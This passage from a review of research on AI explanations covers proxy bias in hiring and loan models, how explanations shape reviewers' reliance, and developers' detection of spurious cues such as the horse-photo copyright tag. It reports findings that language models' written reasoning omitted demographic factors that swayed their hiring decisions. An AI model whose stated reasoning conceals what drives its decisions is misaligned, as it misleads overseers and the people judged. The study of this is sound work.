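Length of employment is a proxy feature in this example, meaning an input that carries information about a protected trait, in this case gender. Postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. The bank could truthfully say that its model has no access to gender, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would not mention it.

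Some proxies for gender are easier to recognise than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a CV-screening system that Amazon abandoned. The system had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Most recruiters would be alarmed to see "women's" highlighted as a reason for rejection, but if the system highlighted a college's name, only those who knew it was a women's college would have reason to worry.

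Language models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender even when a CV is anonymised. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on artificial, anonymised CVs written for Singapore. The languages a candidate spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. CVs that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did systematically better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias, and may have increased it in some models.

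A model's written reasoning may not reveal the bias either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' hiring, loan and admissions decisions but were missing from their reasoning. In hiring, five of seven models favoured female candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning. This is the reverse of Amazon's problem, so a recruiter watching for bias against women would have been watching for the wrong bias. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors more openly than the other models, but race still affected its hiring decisions in ways its reasoning left out.

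These effects were only about 3 to 5%. If a model accepts about half of all candidates and favours one group by four percentage points, an auditor comparing acceptance rates would need roughly 1,200 decisions on each group for the gap to exceed the usual margin of error. A recruiter reading explanations one at a time therefore has no realistic chance of noticing the gap.

### What reviewers do with biased advice

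Reviewers can't be counted on to correct biased advice unprompted. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some races over others. Participants followed even moderately biased advice up to 90% of the time. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. Neither finding concerns explanations, but together they suggest that people can reduce bias if they think for themselves.

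*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested what explanations add by asking 600 lay participants to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies, one of words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one of words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". They then chose 14 biographies on which the two models gave the same answers, so the models' advice differed only in which words were highlighted.

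The advice was right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

| Words highlighted | Correct decisions | Perceived fairness of the AI (1 to 5) | Gender gaps in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | Not asked | About 19 points |
| Job-related | 56.9% | 3.53 | Wider |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 2.54 | Narrower |

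The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the highlights changed which mistakes people made. Without highlights, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points. Participants became more willing to reject the claim that a woman was a teacher, whether or not it was true, and they also mislabelled more of the men professors. The highlights would count as a substantial improvement to an assessor concerned with how harm is shared between men and women, but not to one adding up total harm.

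Highlighting job-related words made the AI look fair, and participants' decisions followed the stereotypes more closely than with no explanation. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the advice when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. Those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. Neither group was better at choosing which recommendations to override.

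A vendor could therefore make reviewers more trusting by selling the model that uses job-related words, even though its advice was just as biased as the other model's. Explanations can also be made to conceal reliance on a protected trait, but both sets of highlights in Schoeffer and colleagues' study showed words that the models really used.

### Noticing bias and following it anyway

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a protected trait with a proxy for it. They asked 350 people to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. In each batch of ten applicants, the model predicted timely repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model counted women's colleges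 against applicants. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The model was a weighted sum, so the researchers could draw the chart directly from its weights.

Participants who saw the charts were more likely to recognise the bias when gender was a feature, but not when attendance at a women's college was a proxy for it. In both groups, people with charts predicted timely repayment for fewer women than people without charts did. Participants who could see that gender counted against women were therefore more likely both to notice the unfairness and to go along with it. In the university group, some participants began to count a women's college against applicants, as the model did. One wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college".

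Accuracy rose in both groups. To imitate biased historical records, the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, which made predictions that followed the model's bias more likely to be correct. The charts led participants to correct less of that bias, but their decisions were still consistently fairer than the model's.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested the effect of adding explanations to recruiting software used by human resources managers. Managers who knew more about AI had a poorer objective understanding of the interfaces, so a company can't assume that its most AI-literate staff will interpret them correctly.

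### Using explanations to search for bias

Explanations did better when a program searched them for signs of bias. Wang and colleagues, whose work on hate-speech detectors appears above, measured bias in a single prediction by changing the social group mentioned in a comment and running the model again:

U(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to its original answer, and each x′ is the same comment with another group substituted. If a model is 80% sure that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but on average 72% sure when the comment is about Christians or Jews, U is 8 percentage points. The researchers then checked whether U was higher when an explanation gave more weight to the words naming the group.

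For comments mentioning race, the best method had a correlation of 0.66 with U on BERT, an older language model, and 0.32 on the newer Qwen3-4B. The method that did best on BERT deletes each word in turn and records how much the output changes in either direction. Kernel SHAP's correlations were only 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3-4B, so a bank that already produces SHAP shares could not assume they would reveal this kind of bias.

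Asking a language model to judge whether the predictions were biased worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions it had made, and those were less biased on average than the ones it passed. The researchers instead used an attribution method to flag the half of the predictions in which the group's name received the most weight. The flagged predictions had an average U of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest.

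Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring U directly on a sample of comments was more reliable and often took fewer resources. For group disparities, such as differences in the rate of false alarms, neither explanations nor direct measurements on samples of 200 to 500 comments predicted the models' ranking better than chance. Direct measurement on a small sample can therefore miss a disparity. Explanations also helped in training, where penalising models for relying on the names of groups reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy.

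The researchers also ran a small audit in which six annotators looked at explanations for 48 comments about race and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The models had classified all 48 comments correctly.

| Explanation method | Correlation of ratings with U | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words, direction ignored | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.26 |
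| Deleting words, direction shown | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, direction ignored | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input times gradient, direction shown | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The method that annotators found easiest to interpret was one of the least helpful. The audit used so few comments that chance could account for much of the difference between methods. It also had no condition without explanations, so the annotators might have done equally well by reading the comments alone. They also knew to look for racial bias, whereas a moderator working through a queue of comments usually isn't looking for it.

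The comments named the groups in question, and the researchers had a list of the relevant words. An auditor can check in the same way whether the word "women's" affects a CV screener's output, but must already suspect that hobbies or college names matter before searching for those.

### Showing reviewers the measured gap

The alternative to explaining an output is to tell reviewers how the system treats different groups. In the bank example, a loan officer would learn that the model approves women at 71% of the rate for men. This rate is measured over many decisions, and the officer doesn't have to infer it from the reasons given for any one of them.

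Goyal and colleagues tested this in the second half of their experiment. After the first ten applicants, they told participants that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this ratio above 80% to avoid discrimination. The invented bank would also fall below 80%. Some participants in the university group also saw which colleges were associated with women.

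Among people without charts, the disclosure did not make decisions significantly fairer, even when they also learned about the colleges and recognised that the model was unfair. A reviewer who knows that the model accepts too few women still has to decide which ones it wrongly refused. Among people in the university group who had charts, the disclosure led to more favourable predictions for women and narrowed the gap. One participant was not persuaded and wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

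However, people with both charts and disclosure made no fairer decisions than people who had seen neither. The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. Everyone received some disclosure before the second batch, so part of the improvement might have come from practice or from the survey questions about fairness between the batches.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers asked 48 lay participants in the United States to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on real criminal records. They matched the criminal histories across race and sex, so that neither helped predict who would reoffend. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart, which the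 researchers call a fairness explanation, showed the size and direction of the AI's overall bias and which features contributed to it, but it did not explain individual recommendations.

A random-number generator, not a real AI, produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low. The researchers also balanced the advice so that it was right half the time and favoured no group. The charts therefore contained no information about the advice they accompanied. The experiment can test whether a warning about bias makes people treat groups more equally, but not whether it helps them find biased recommendations.

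On most measures, participants' decisions differed less between groups with the charts than when they worked alone. The improvement over advice without charts was smaller, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The abstract says the charts "marginally improved fairness" over the balanced advice, while the conclusion calls the decisions "significantly fairer" than those made with unexplained advice. The p-values published for these gaps compare all three conditions at once, so they don't show which description is right.

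| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap expected from chance alone | About 27 points | About 19 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues' measure of the accuracy gap has a serious problem. It ignores the direction of each person's gap, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. Even someone who treated both races identically would usually show a gap, and it would tend to be larger when they made fewer decisions. The last row gives the average gap for people with a 60% chance of being right about any candidate of either race, which is close to participants' actual accuracy. The observed gaps are no larger than these. The researchers report that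 a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but given these figures, the charts may not have reduced the accuracy gap at all.

The charts also did not clearly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.305). Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and participants found the system harder to use with the charts.

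Weak evidence suggests that reporting measured group disparities helps reviewers decide more fairly than explaining single outputs does. Explanations of single outputs made loan decisions less fair, and they made judgements about professors and teachers more or less fair depending on which words they highlighted. Disparity reports did better in two experiments, but in one they only offset the harm done by explanations, and in the other the disparities were invented. A measured disparity is also useful without a reviewer. If a bank learns that its employment rule turns away women who would have repaid their loans, it can change the rule.

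## Conditions under which explanations help reviewers catch errors

In the experiments described so far, explanations of single outputs seldom helped people reject wrong outputs, but there were exceptions. Researchers have proposed several conditions that might account for these exceptions. Some concern the explanation, such as how easily a reviewer can check it, and others concern how the reviewer works, such as whether they ever learn that a decision was wrong.

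### Checks that take less work than the task

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, finding out whether a maze has a way out can take a long search, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a reviewer can't use a list of feature weights to verify whether a loan applicant would repay.

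On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Even if an AI's justification doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, a reviewer who can confirm the justification still ends up with the right answer. Faithfulness remains essential for an engineer looking for a fault in the model or an applicant who wants to know what counted against her.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tests, there was no such gain, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence score produced the gain without an explanation. The classification matches the results perfectly, but Fok and Weld made it when the results were already known. An experiment that varied the effort of checking while keeping the task the same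 would provide stronger evidence.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al.) found that explanations detectably reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, only when the task was hard. Participants were asked which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. On the hard mazes, which had 50 by 50 squares, drawing the AI's route as an explanation reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If that estimate is in log-odds, as seems likely, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the route.

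A line showing the route through the maze reduced overreliance, but writing the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had no detectable effect. People had to trace the listed directions through the maze themselves. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. People therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, which suggests that employers as well as software designers can influence overreliance.

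In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But a system that can mark where its own route fails has already detected the error, so no reviewer is needed to catch it.

The drawn routes were also ideal explanations, because they were correct whenever the AI was right and ran through a wall whenever it was wrong. A saliency map can look equally convincing in both cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried the idea in two studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, highlighting the passage that contained the AI's answer. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not appear large. They suspect people could skim even the longer texts for the answer, so the highlights saved little effort.

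Some kinds of output can also be easier to check than others. If the AI's route crosses a wall, a reviewer can tell that the route fails, but not that the maze has no way out. A reviewer can quickly inspect a patch that the bleeding detector has highlighted, but a scan it has cleared has no highlight to check.

### Quotations without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested checking that takes little effort on a more realistic task. They asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web and judged each sentence, and the main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Some people saw only its search results and selected passages quoted word for word, while others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

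When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the evidence it quoted judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. Readers can compare a quotation with the sentence being checked, so the quotation may be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

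In a later round, the same pool of participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer detectably improved accuracy, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, reduced it. An explanation's effect on new staff may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the same staff a year later.

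The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Citations and visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. Editing out contradictions to make the text smoother could therefore make errors harder to catch.

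### Learning from outcomes

Reviewers may also learn when to trust an explanation by finding out which outputs were wrong. A radiologist who hears that several highlighted patches near the middle of the brain turned out to be calcium will check the next one more closely. Without that feedback, the radiologist could see hundreds of such highlights without learning when to distrust them.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues re-analyzed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. They compared experiments in which participants were told the correct answer after each case with experiments in which they were not. They measured how well people with AI did relative to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

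| Experiments | Number of results | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

For the loan officers whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would be associated with results about 3 points below the better of the officers and the model without feedback, and about 3 points above with it. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference, so explanations and feedback may work best together.

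The evidence for this is thin. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, just 24 results combined it with explanations, and the interval for those results includes zero. None of the experiments randomised who received feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways that helped participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding another characteristic of the experiments, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

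People can also do better on this measure without catching more errors. In three studies with data on each decision, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was more accurate than they were, provided they had informative signals. They could have done so simply by accepting more of its outputs.

Feedback may also have contributed to the maze results. Participants found out immediately whether each practice answer was right, including those they gave with the AI's help, so they could learn what a faulty route looked like before the test began. Few reviewers get such training. The typical experiment in the re-analysis gave participants neither feedback nor practice, so its results may understate what people could do with explanations after training.

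### Making people think first

If reviewers skip explanations because checking takes effort, a designer can make it harder to skip them. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient whose replacement would cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements with reasons, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

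Some participants saw this advice at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table pools these three designs, so its last column does not show how well deciding first works by itself.

| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

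Forced engagement recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, but they would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. The 8% is also evidence that an explanation can make an error easy to find without giving people a reason to look for it. Participants could have found the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, which clearly showed the rice or bread missing from the list, but hardly any did.

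Accuracy over all meals was almost the same with and without forcing, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI gave wrong advice on 250 of 1,000 meals, forcing would produce about 48 more correct answers on those meals and about 38 fewer on the other 750. This trade-off is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring correct advice. However, Spillner and colleagues note that people liked the forcing designs less, and staff may look for ways around an interface they dislike.

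Later results are mixed. In the study of university dropouts, Spillner and colleagues made everyone decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, yet most participants still paid little attention to the explanations. When participants took twice as long over their first choice, their odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 18% lower. The researchers ask whether deciding first makes people attached to their own answer, which would lead them to resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

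### Arguments in place of a recommendation

A more radical change is to withhold the recommendation, so that reviewers have no single answer to accept automatically. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user.

EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI explanations help people make these reports correctly. Their 450 participants, all in Germany, went through an invented social media feed containing two illegal posts and chose the provision of German criminal law that each one broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions. The AI assistance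 was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. This is one of the largest improvements in any experiment on reviewers. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% with arguments and 86.7% with a suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

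The improvement depended on the kind of error. The researchers made the AI favour a provision that was close to the right one, too broad, or irrelevant. The table gives an example of each for a post that incites hatred. It also shows the change in the odds of a correct choice, based on the published estimates.

| Error | Provision the AI favoured | Odds of a correct choice with arguments, relative to a single suggestion |
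|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Incitement to crime | 11 times |
| Too broad | Defamation of religion | 4.4 times |
| Out of scope | Data forgery | 0.8 times |

These estimates imply that the advantage disappeared when the suggestion was irrelevant, although Sekwenz and colleagues describe it as present for every type of error. Their separate analysis of how far people's choices were from the right provision also suggests that it disappeared. People can already see that a hateful post is not data forgery, so they probably learned little from the arguments. The design helped most with plausible errors, the ones reviewers are most likely to miss.

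Choosing the right provision did not make people more restrained. When the AI favoured a provision that was too broad, 91.7% of people given arguments asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those given a single suggestion. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the arguments prevented excessive removal. When the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, almost nobody in either group used the option to mark a case as out of scope, which the researchers attribute to a limitation of their measure or interface. The reasons participants wrote in their reports were also no better with arguments than with a single suggestion.

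People who saw arguments did not see a highlighted answer, so the gain may have come from removing the recommendation rather than from adding the arguments. When the arguments favoured the wrong provision, they often gave the other options only weak or placeholder text, so their content is very unlikely to have pointed people to the right answer.

Other tests found less benefit from these arguments. In the exam experiment described above, arguments for and against an answer led to no higher overall accuracy than the model's reasoning trace. Jain and colleagues included a condition in which the fact-checker argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it was not. This did not mislead people when the fact-checker's own verdict was wrong, but it did not help them when the verdict was right. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored it.

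### Knowing where the system is weak

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence for themselves from remedies that help them understand the system and its reliability. Telling reviewers where a system tends to fail is the second type. Fok and Weld use the analogy of a photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a system seldom raises false alarms can accept its positive outputs and focus on the negative ones.

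The main experiment on this is Rieger and colleagues' *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025), whose title gives the result. In a dynamic control task, a person has to keep adjusting a system as it changes, so the finding may not carry over to someone who judges separate cases, such as scans or loan applications.

Such information could help a radiologist. Suppose, hypothetically, that the bleeding detector is wrong on 2% of all scans but on 20% of scans with calcium deposits, which make up 5% of the total. Half of its errors then fall within that 5%. A radiologist who knows this can concentrate on those scans and will find an error in one of every five on average, instead of one of every fifty.

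In the DeepMind study, the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident made up about 15% of the total but contained nearly half of its errors. Reviewers can therefore use confidence scores to find weak spots that nobody has described in advance, if the scores are well calibrated, as these roughly were.

A warning must identify the doubtful cases to work, and the disclosure about women's acceptance rates in the loan experiment did not. The developer must also have discovered the weakness. If the detector starts missing bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner, a radiologist relying on an old list of weaknesses may trust it on the scans where it now fails.

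A list of a system's weaknesses is also not an explanation in the sense used here, because it shows when the system errs but not why. A vendor could produce one by testing the system on cases with known answers, even if the model is completely opaque.

### Time, feedback and rare errors

Reviewers rarely have all of these conditions in practice. How easily they can check an explanation depends mostly on the task. A doctor can compare a suggested drug with the guideline that the software cites, and a fact-checker can open the source. A loan officer cannot check a prediction about repayment in this way, because the outcome is not yet settled when the officer decides. The officer can verify that the file records the applicant's debts correctly, but this would catch an error in the data, not an error of judgement.

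Time pressure makes even a quick check less effective. A 30-second wait before each output would take 50 minutes a day from a radiologist who reads 100 scans. Colleagues' behavior also matters, according to a computer simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026). When simulated workers could see others using AI outputs without checking them, making checks easier did not reduce the harm from overreliance, but letting workers see that others were checking did. A simulation cannot establish how real hospital staff behave, but it suggests one reason a good interface might fail in a department where nobody seems to check.

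Feedback is often late or one-sided. A radiologist may hear within days that a patient sent home had a bleed, if the patient returns to the same hospital. A bank takes months or years to learn whether an approved loan will be repaid, and by then the officer will hardly remember the explanation that came with it. The bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so officers can learn to distrust the model's approvals but not its refusals.

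Errors are also much rarer at work than in these experiments, where the AI was wrong in between a fifth and a half of cases. When errors are rare, a design that makes people more sceptical in general can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose reviewers behaved as they did in the meal and illegal-content experiments, but only 20 of every 1,000 outputs were wrong. They would make about four more correct decisions on those 20 with forced engagement, and about six more with arguments for and against. With either design, they would also make nearly 50 more mistakes on the 980 correct outputs.

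The estimates of those extra mistakes are rough, and the ones for the arguments could be due to chance. If they are right, forced engagement reduces total harm only when accepting an error does more than about 13 times as much harm as overriding a correct output. For the arguments, the threshold is about eight times. A hospital could easily justify that tradeoff for scans that its detector has cleared, because a missed bleed does far more harm than a second reading. A bank would find it harder to justify for small loans, unless it used the slower procedure only for the applications its model most often gets wrong.

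## Explanations used by developers and auditors before release

The case for counting explainability as safety evidence is strongest before release. A developer testing a model can spend weeks on it, run it on thousands of cases with known answers, and change an input to see what happens, all before anyone outside the company is exposed to its errors. People who review a model's output on the job have little time and seldom learn whether they were right. The developer also has to find a fault only once, whereas radiologists would have to catch it on every scan it affects.

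The claim is especially strong for spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the data but have no real connection to it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) mentions pneumonia detectors that learned to recognise the hospital system an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault when the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, because the cue works just as well on them.

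### The tag on the horse photographs

A heatmap showed that an image classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models were very accurate on the test photographs. The researchers used an attribution method that passes a model's output score backwards through the model, dividing it at each stage until every pixel has a share.

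The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The researchers edited some images to test whether the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse photographs greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence that they showed horses, but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

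*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs overlooked the tags for many years. It adds that the heatmap for a single test image can reveal such a fault.

Someone still has to look at the right heatmap to notice a fault, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups heatmaps with similar patterns. For the older classifier, it separated photographs recognised by the horse and rider from those recognised by the tag or by the hurdles in the background. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the photographs square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue.

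### Removing the cue

The horse study was mainly about diagnosis. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) presents ways to repair models that rely on unintended cues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The simplest repair is to delete every image that contains the cue and retrain the model, but this also discards whatever else the model could have learned from those images.

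One of their alternatives adds the cue to images of other classes and continues the training. Once cars and aeroplanes have source tags too, a tag no longer indicates a horse. The other leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researchers first find the direction in which these numbers move when the cue is present, and then reset each image's position along that direction to a typical value for images without the cue:

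a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here a is the list of activations for one image, v is the direction of the cue (scaled to length 1), and z is the average for images without the cue. In an invented example, a classifier adds a score for horse features to a score for the tag and answers "horse" if the total is above 0.5. Images without a tag have a tag score of 0.1.

| Photograph | Horse features | Tag | Total before repair | Total after repair |
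|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a tag | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 (horse) | 0.2 (not a horse) |
| Horse with a tag | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 (horse) | 0.9 (horse) |
| Horse without a tag | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 (horse) | 0.9 (horse) |

Anders and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced models' reliance on spurious cues in tests on datasets that included everyday photographs, faces and skin lesions. The correction works cleanly in the example because the tag has its own direction, but in a real network the cue may share its direction with a useful feature. Pahde and colleagues warn that a skin-cancer model may represent the colour patterns of a dangerous lesion together with natural variations in skin tone, so suppressing one could damage the other.

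A third kind of repair penalises the model during training whenever its heatmap highlights the wrong region. Anders and colleagues point out that a model can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, so this repair may improve the heatmap while the model keeps using the cue. The insulin researchers faced a similar difficulty when they made explanations conform to medical knowledge. After any repair, the surest check is to paste the tag onto a car again and see whether the model's answer changes.

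### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Published successes such as the horse tag do not show how often the same explanation methods miss a hidden fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately planting faults. They trained models to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten dog breeds. For the faulty models, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

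To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to that class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then scored the visual similarity between heatmaps from four attribution methods and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. Identical heatmaps score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Each score below is for images that contained the tag.

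| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and on the dog photographs the difference between the two cases was small. With the plain gradient, heatmaps from the model that did not rely on the tag matched it slightly better than those from the faulty model. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag on a photograph of a beagle would have learned very little about whether the model was using it. Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap, perhaps only because it behaves much like an edge detector and a tag has sharp edges.

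Blurred backgrounds were much harder to detect. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the faulty models' heatmaps and the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the tester knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared faulty and sound models on images without the cue, which may be all that a tester has. When the cue was a hospital tag on hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal an unknown cue. The lower figures don't quite establish this, because the researchers class similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But a tester who has only the faulty model cannot make the comparison, and even a clear difference would not identify the tag as the cause.

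Two other types of explanation also depended on what the tester already suspected. One, called TCAV, measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the tester defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for faulty and sound models did not detectably differ. The other type finds the training images that most influenced an output. It found tagged training images if the tester chose a tagged image to explain, but a tester who doesn't suspect tags has no reason to choose one.

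### What 200 testers recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to inspect dog-breed models and say whether they would recommend them for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
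|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
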